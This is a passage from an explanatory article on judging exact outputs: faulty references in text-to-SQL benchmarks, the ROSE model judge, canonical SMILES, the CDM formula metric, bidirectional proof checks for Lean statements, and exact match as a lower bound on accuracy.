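### When the reference query is the problem

The leader's newly rejected queries make up about a sixth of those that execution accuracy accepts on BIRD, but most of them are probably not wrong. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 of these queries and found that only 26 percent of the differences came from a wrong candidate. Another 10 percent came from ambiguous questions, and in most of the remaining cases the reference was at fault. If the sample is representative, only about 3.5 of the 13.5 points that the leader lost were its own errors.

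One BIRD question is about the birth date of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The reference query uses the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. The intended condition was evidently "neither - nor +-", but the database treats the text '+-' on its own as false, so the second half does nothing. The faulty reference and a correct query return the same date on BIRD's own database, so execution accuracy doesn't reveal the mistake. In the search, all ten systems disagreed with 36 references, including this one, and 31 of the 36 were faulty.

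Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited the references in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*. An AI agent checked each example by running its own queries on the database, and human experts then decided every case it flagged. They found errors in 52.8 percent of the 498 examples in BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD, and in 62.8 percent of 121 examples from Spider 2.0-Snow, a successor to Spider. In one example, the question is about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query uses a column that includes kindergarten. These figures include ambiguous questions, so the share of references that are plainly wrong is lower.

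Jin and colleagues corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions and tested 16 systems on both versions. One system, CHESS, rose from 62 to 81 percent and from seventh place to first. The rank correlation between the two versions was only 0.32. With 100 questions, chance probably explains some of the movement among closely matched systems, but not a gain of 19 points.

Execution accuracy can also reject a correct candidate when the reference is correct. Pourreza and Rafiei (2023), in *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks*, reexamined the Spider queries that two leading systems were marked as failing. Of these, 25 percent were correct for one system and 87 percent for the other, which used GPT-4. In one case the question asked for the names of car makers, and the candidate returned "Ford Motor Company" where the reference returned "Ford". Results can also differ because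 of ties. If two students share the highest grade, one query may return both and another only one. Between 21 and 24 percent of the development queries in the three benchmarks they studied could be affected by ties.

A reasonable response is to ask whether the query answers the question, and to treat the reference as evidence only. Pei, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE*, do this with a language model in two roles. The first role judges the candidate from the question and the database without seeing the reference. The second sees the reference and tries to overturn a favorable verdict. They compared ROSE and older measures with the judgments of experts on 585 queries. The published accuracy, F1 and agreement figures are enough to reconstruct the counts:

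| Measure | Correct queries accepted (of 426) | Wrong queries accepted (of 159) | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 4 | 0 | 0.01 |
| ETM | 49 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Execution accuracy | 171 | 3 | 0.26 |
| ROSE, using OpenAI's o3 | 387 | 9 | 0.80 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Exact match accepted no incorrect queries, but it was almost useless because it rejected more than 99% of the correct ones.

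Execution accuracy probably does better than this in ordinary use. Only 30 percent of these 585 queries passed it, but the systems that supplied many of them pass on about half to three quarters of BIRD Mini-Dev. The sample must therefore contain unusually many queries whose results differ from the reference's. Pei and colleagues also kept only the cases on which two experts agreed, which they acknowledge may have removed the harder ones.

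The two low scores for ETM and execution accuracy also reflect a different standard of correctness. Ascoli and colleagues found that ETM wrongly rejected at most 2.7 percent of queries, but they judged whether a query was equivalent to the reference, while Pei and colleagues judged whether it answered the question. A query that interprets an ambiguous question differently from the reference can answer the question without being equivalent to the reference.

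The choice of standard changes which system looks best. On BIRD Mini-Dev, GPT-5 has an execution accuracy of 55.7 percent and a ROSE score of 88.9, while CSC-SQL, which uses a model trained for SQL, has 71.5 percent and 78.3. Pei and colleagues attribute the difference largely to faulty references and ambiguous questions, and say that training on BIRD teaches a model to copy the dataset's conventions. ROSE also has weaknesses. Its kappa fell to 0.70 and 0.64 with two other language models as the judge, and a judge made by OpenAI might be biased toward GPT-5.

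How strict the check should be depends on how the query will be used. Zeng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Taming SQL Complexity*, distinguish semantic equivalence, where two queries return the same results on every possible database, from weak equivalence, where they most likely return the same results on the databases people use in practice. They argue that in a business tool, rejecting a useful query may do more harm than accepting one with a minor flaw. That seems right when an analyst looks at the result, but much less so when a payroll program runs the same query every month on new data.

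### Molecules: one standard spelling

A SMILES string lists the atoms of a molecule in the order a program visits them. The program can start at any atom and take the branches in any order, so one molecule can have many strings. Ethanol can be written as CCO, OCC or C(O)C, where the parentheses enclose a branch.

Aspirin is a better example for overlap metrics because its string is longer. The reference is

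`CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`

The string `OC(=O)c1ccccc1OC(C)=O` is also aspirin, written from the other end, and contains the same 21 characters as the reference in a different order. Replacing the seventh character of the reference, an O for oxygen, with N for nitrogen gives a different compound, N-acetylanthranilic acid. With characters as tokens, the correct string scores 0.59 on BLEU and the wrong one 0.87.

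Canonicalization solves this. A program such as RDKit, a free chemistry toolkit, reads the string, rebuilds the molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds, and numbers the atoms by a fixed procedure that depends only on the structure. It then uses those numbers to order the atoms in a new string. Both spellings of aspirin become the same string and the nitrogen compound becomes a different one, so exact match gives the right result for both candidates.

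The evaluator has to convert both strings to canonical form with the same program, since different programs number atoms differently. Some substances switch rapidly between two arrangements of their atoms, and ordinary canonicalization gives each arrangement its own string. A chemist should decide before the test whether to count both as one answer.

A candidate that the program can't read as a molecule counts as wrong. How many errors this catches depends on the notation. According to Campos and Ji, a small random change leaves only 18.1 percent of SMILES strings valid, whereas in SELFIES, a newer notation, every string remains a valid molecule. A high rate of valid outputs is therefore an achievement only in SMILES, and even there it doesn't show that the molecules are the right ones.

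Papers on molecules often report fingerprint similarity as well. A fingerprint is a list of bits that records which structural features a molecule has. One common type, MACCS, checks for 166 specific substructures. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is

features that both have ÷ features that at least one has

If one molecule has 20 features, another has 21 and they share 19, their similarity is 19/22, or 0.86. Campos and Ji note that pairs scoring above 0.85 tend to have similar characteristics and activities, so the score is useful to a chemist looking for substances that might behave alike.

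A chemist can't tell from fingerprint similarity whether a model has named the right substance, even when the score is perfect. One fingerprint in Campos and Ji records the linear fragments of a molecule up to length seven. Decane and undecane, straight chains of 10 and 11 carbon atoms, contain the same short fragments, so their similarity is 1 if the fingerprint records only which fragments occur. Yet they are different substances with different boiling points. Fingerprint similarity is still a better form of partial credit than BLEU because it compares structures instead of spellings.

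### Formulas: comparing what the reader sees

LaTeX is the language in which most mathematicians and physicists write formulas. Its source code describes how a formula should look, and several systems now convert a picture of a formula into that code. Suppose the reference is

`\frac{a}{b} + x^2`

which prints a fraction, a plus sign and x squared. The source `{a \over b} + x^{2}` prints the same thing. The source `\frac{a}{b} + x_2` prints x with a small 2 below it, which usually names a variable and has nothing to do with squaring. If each command and symbol is a token, all three sources have 11 tokens. The correct variant has a BLEU score of 0.44 and the wrong one 0.81.

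Normalizing the source helps with simple cases, such as the optional braces around the 2, but LaTeX has too many ways to produce the same picture for a list of rules to cover them all. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) therefore compared the pictures. Their paper, *Image Over Text*, introduced Character Detection Matching (CDM), which works as follows:

1. The program gives every symbol in the source its own color and renders both formulas as images.
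2. It uses the colors to find the box that each symbol occupies on the page.
3. It pairs the symbols of the candidate with those of the reference, choosing the set of pairs with the lowest total cost. The cost of a pair depends on whether the symbols are the same, how far apart they are, and whether they come at a similar point in the formula.
4. It discards pairs of different symbols, and pairs whose positions don't fit the overall alignment of the two images. A formula that is merely shifted or slightly larger therefore loses nothing.
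5. It computes an F1 score from the pairs that remain.

In the example, each formula has six visible symbols, counting the fraction bar. The correct variant matches on all six and scores 1. The incorrect variant has the 2 in the wrong place. If the program discards the pair of 2s, five symbols match and the score is 2 × 5 ÷ (6 + 6), or 0.83.

Wang, Wu and colleagues also showed people formulas with their BLEU and CDM scores and asked which score fitted better. They preferred CDM in roughly two thirds of cases and found both scores acceptable in most of the others. This supports CDM as a measure of how good a transcription looks. It is weaker evidence that CDM measures exactness, since people can reasonably prefer a score of 0.83 to one of 0.44 without thinking that 0.83 means "correct".

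CDM does not penalize harmless differences in spelling, but like ROUGE, it takes off little for a single error in a long output. A formula of S symbols with one wrong scores 1 − 1/S, so a wrong exponent in a formula of 50 symbols still leaves a score of 0.98. For exact tasks, the useful figure is the share of formulas with a CDM of exactly 1, which Wang, Wu and colleagues also report.

Judging a formula by its appearance suits transcription, where the task is to reproduce what is on the page, but not problem solving, where a correct answer can look different from the reference. For example, "x + 1" and "1 + x" are equal, so an evaluator who wants to accept both needs algebra software to test whether their difference is zero.

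### Formal statements: proving each from the other

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs that a computer can check. Translating a theorem from English into Lean is called autoformalization, and the first step is to get the statement right, before anyone tries to prove it. Take "the square of a positive whole number is at least 1":

`example (n : ℕ) (h : 0 < n) : 1 ≤ n * n`

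The first parentheses introduce a natural number n, the second assume that it is greater than 0, and the part after the last colon is the claim. Here are two candidates:

| Candidate | Meaning | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| `example (a : ℕ) (ha : a ≠ 0) : 1 ≤ a * a` | the same | 0.30 |
| `example (n : ℕ) (h : 0 < n) : 1 < n * n` | false when n is 1 | 0.85 |

The first candidate renames the variable and says "not zero" instead of "greater than zero", which is equivalent for natural numbers. These changes leave only two of its 16 4-grams intact. The second candidate has one wrong symbol.

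Azerbayev and colleagues (2023) found the same weakness in real outputs. On *ProofNet*, their benchmark of 371 theorems from undergraduate mathematics, BLEU scores did not track experts' judgments of whether a model had translated a statement correctly.

Many researchers report how many statements pass Lean's type-checker, which tests whether the parts of an expression fit together. The type-checker would reject "1 ≤ h", because h is an assumption and not a number. It accepts both candidates above, including the false one. It would also accept a version that assumes "n < 0". No natural number is below zero, so that version would be true only because it never applies, and Lean could even prove it. Like compiling a program, type-checking can show that something is wrong, but it provides little evidence that a statement has the intended meaning.

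Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) proposed a check called BEq in *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization*. It tries to prove the candidate statement from the reference, and the reference from the candidate. For the first candidate, Lean assumes the reference, takes a nonzero number a, derives that a is greater than zero, and applies the reference to prove the candidate. It then assumes the candidate and proves the reference in a similar way. Both proofs succeed, so the statements are equivalent.

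The false candidate shows why a check must prove each statement from the other. If 1 is less than n × n for every positive n, then 1 is also at most n × n, so the reference follows from the candidate. The reverse proof fails at n = 1, because 1 is not less than 1 × 1. A check in the first direction alone would accept the false candidate, since a false assumption can be used to prove anything.

If the reference and the candidate are both true but unrelated, such as the theorem above and "2 + 2 = 4", a strong enough prover could still show them to be equivalent by proving each from scratch, without using the other as an assumption. BEq therefore limits the prover to a small set of basic steps. As a result, it rejects some statements that are equivalent but need more than a few basic steps to prove so. A stronger prover would lead to fewer rejections of correct translations but risk accepting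 more unrelated ones.

In BEq, a language model proposes the proof steps and Lean checks them. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) presents a variant, BEq+, that replaces the language model with a fixed series of Lean's own proof commands, so it gives the same verdict every time and runs on an ordinary processor. BEq+ can still miss a proof, so a failure means only that it found none. A disputed case then needs either a person who can read both statements or a stronger prover, with someone checking that its proof uses the assumption.

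### What each check costs and where it fails

| Check | Cost | Wrong answers it can accept | Correct answers it can reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match after safe normalization | Almost nothing | None, if the reference is right | Any other wording |
| Exact set match (SQL) | A parser | Errors in parts it ignores, such as join conditions in Spider's program | Queries built in a different way |
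| Execution on one database (SQL) | Two query runs | Queries that agree by coincidence | Other valid readings of the question, other handling of ties |
| Test suite (SQL) | About 60 times as much running time, plus building the suite | Differences that no database in the suite exposes | The same as for one database |
| Search for a separating database (SQL) | Usually seconds per query | Differences that need more rows or unsupported commands | Other valid readings of the question |
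| Canonical SMILES | Almost nothing | None, if the program keeps all the chemistry | Alternative forms of one substance |
| CDM equal to 1 (LaTeX) | Rendering two images | Different formulas that look alike | Equal formulas that look different |
| Proof in both directions (Lean) | Repeated proof attempts | Unrelated true statements, if the prover is too strong | Equivalences that the prover can't establish |

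The search for a separating database also works only on SQL that its solver supports. It could handle at least 93 percent of the relevant queries on BIRD, but only 51 to 61 percent on Spider 2.0, where many queries use unsupported commands.

An evaluator can run these checks from fastest to slowest. It needs to execute a candidate or search for a proof only if the candidate still differs from the reference after safe normalization.

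### Exact match as a lower bound

The first row of the table leads to a useful rule. For each output i, let Mᵢ be 1 if the candidate equals the reference after normalization and 0 otherwise, and let Cᵢ be 1 if the candidate is correct. Assume that every reference is correct, and that the normalization never makes two strings with different meanings equal. If Mᵢ = 1, the candidate means the same as a correct reference, so Cᵢ = 1. If Mᵢ = 0, the candidate may be right or wrong. In both cases Mᵢ ≤ Cᵢ, and averaging over the test set gives

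exact-match accuracy ≤ true accuracy

A system with an exact-match accuracy of 40 percent therefore got at least 40 percent of these outputs right. A BLEU score of 0.40, or even 0.95, gives no such lower bound, because every output could still be wrong.

Zhong and colleagues extend this into a chain for SQL. A query that matches the reference exactly is equivalent to it, an equivalent query passes the test suite, and a query that passes the test suite also passes on a single database that belongs to it. So

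exact match ≤ equivalent to the reference ≤ test-suite accuracy ≤ accuracy on one database

The upper limits apply to equivalence with the reference, which isn't always the same as correctness. In Pei and colleagues' sample, exact match accepted 0.7 percent of the queries and execution accepted 29.7 percent, but the experts considered 72.8 percent correct. Exact match was still a lower bound on correctness, but execution accuracy was not an upper bound, because many correct queries gave a different result from the reference.

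The rule fails if references are wrong. Let e be the share of test items with a wrong reference. A match then guarantees a correct answer only on the other items, so the most that an evaluator can say is

true accuracy ≥ exact-match accuracy − e

If a system's exact-match accuracy is 60 percent and 10 percent of the references are wrong, at least 50 percent of its outputs are right. With the same score and the error rates that Jin and colleagues found, that minimum would be very low.

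A match score is also not a lower bound on accuracy if the comparison ignores differences that change meaning. Spider's original set match ignored join conditions, so it accepted queries that combined the wrong rows. Lowercasing causes the same problem in SMILES, a text notation for molecules, where `C` is an ordinary carbon atom and `c` is one in an aromatic ring. It turns cyclohexane, `C1CCCCC1`, into benzene, `c1ccccc1`.
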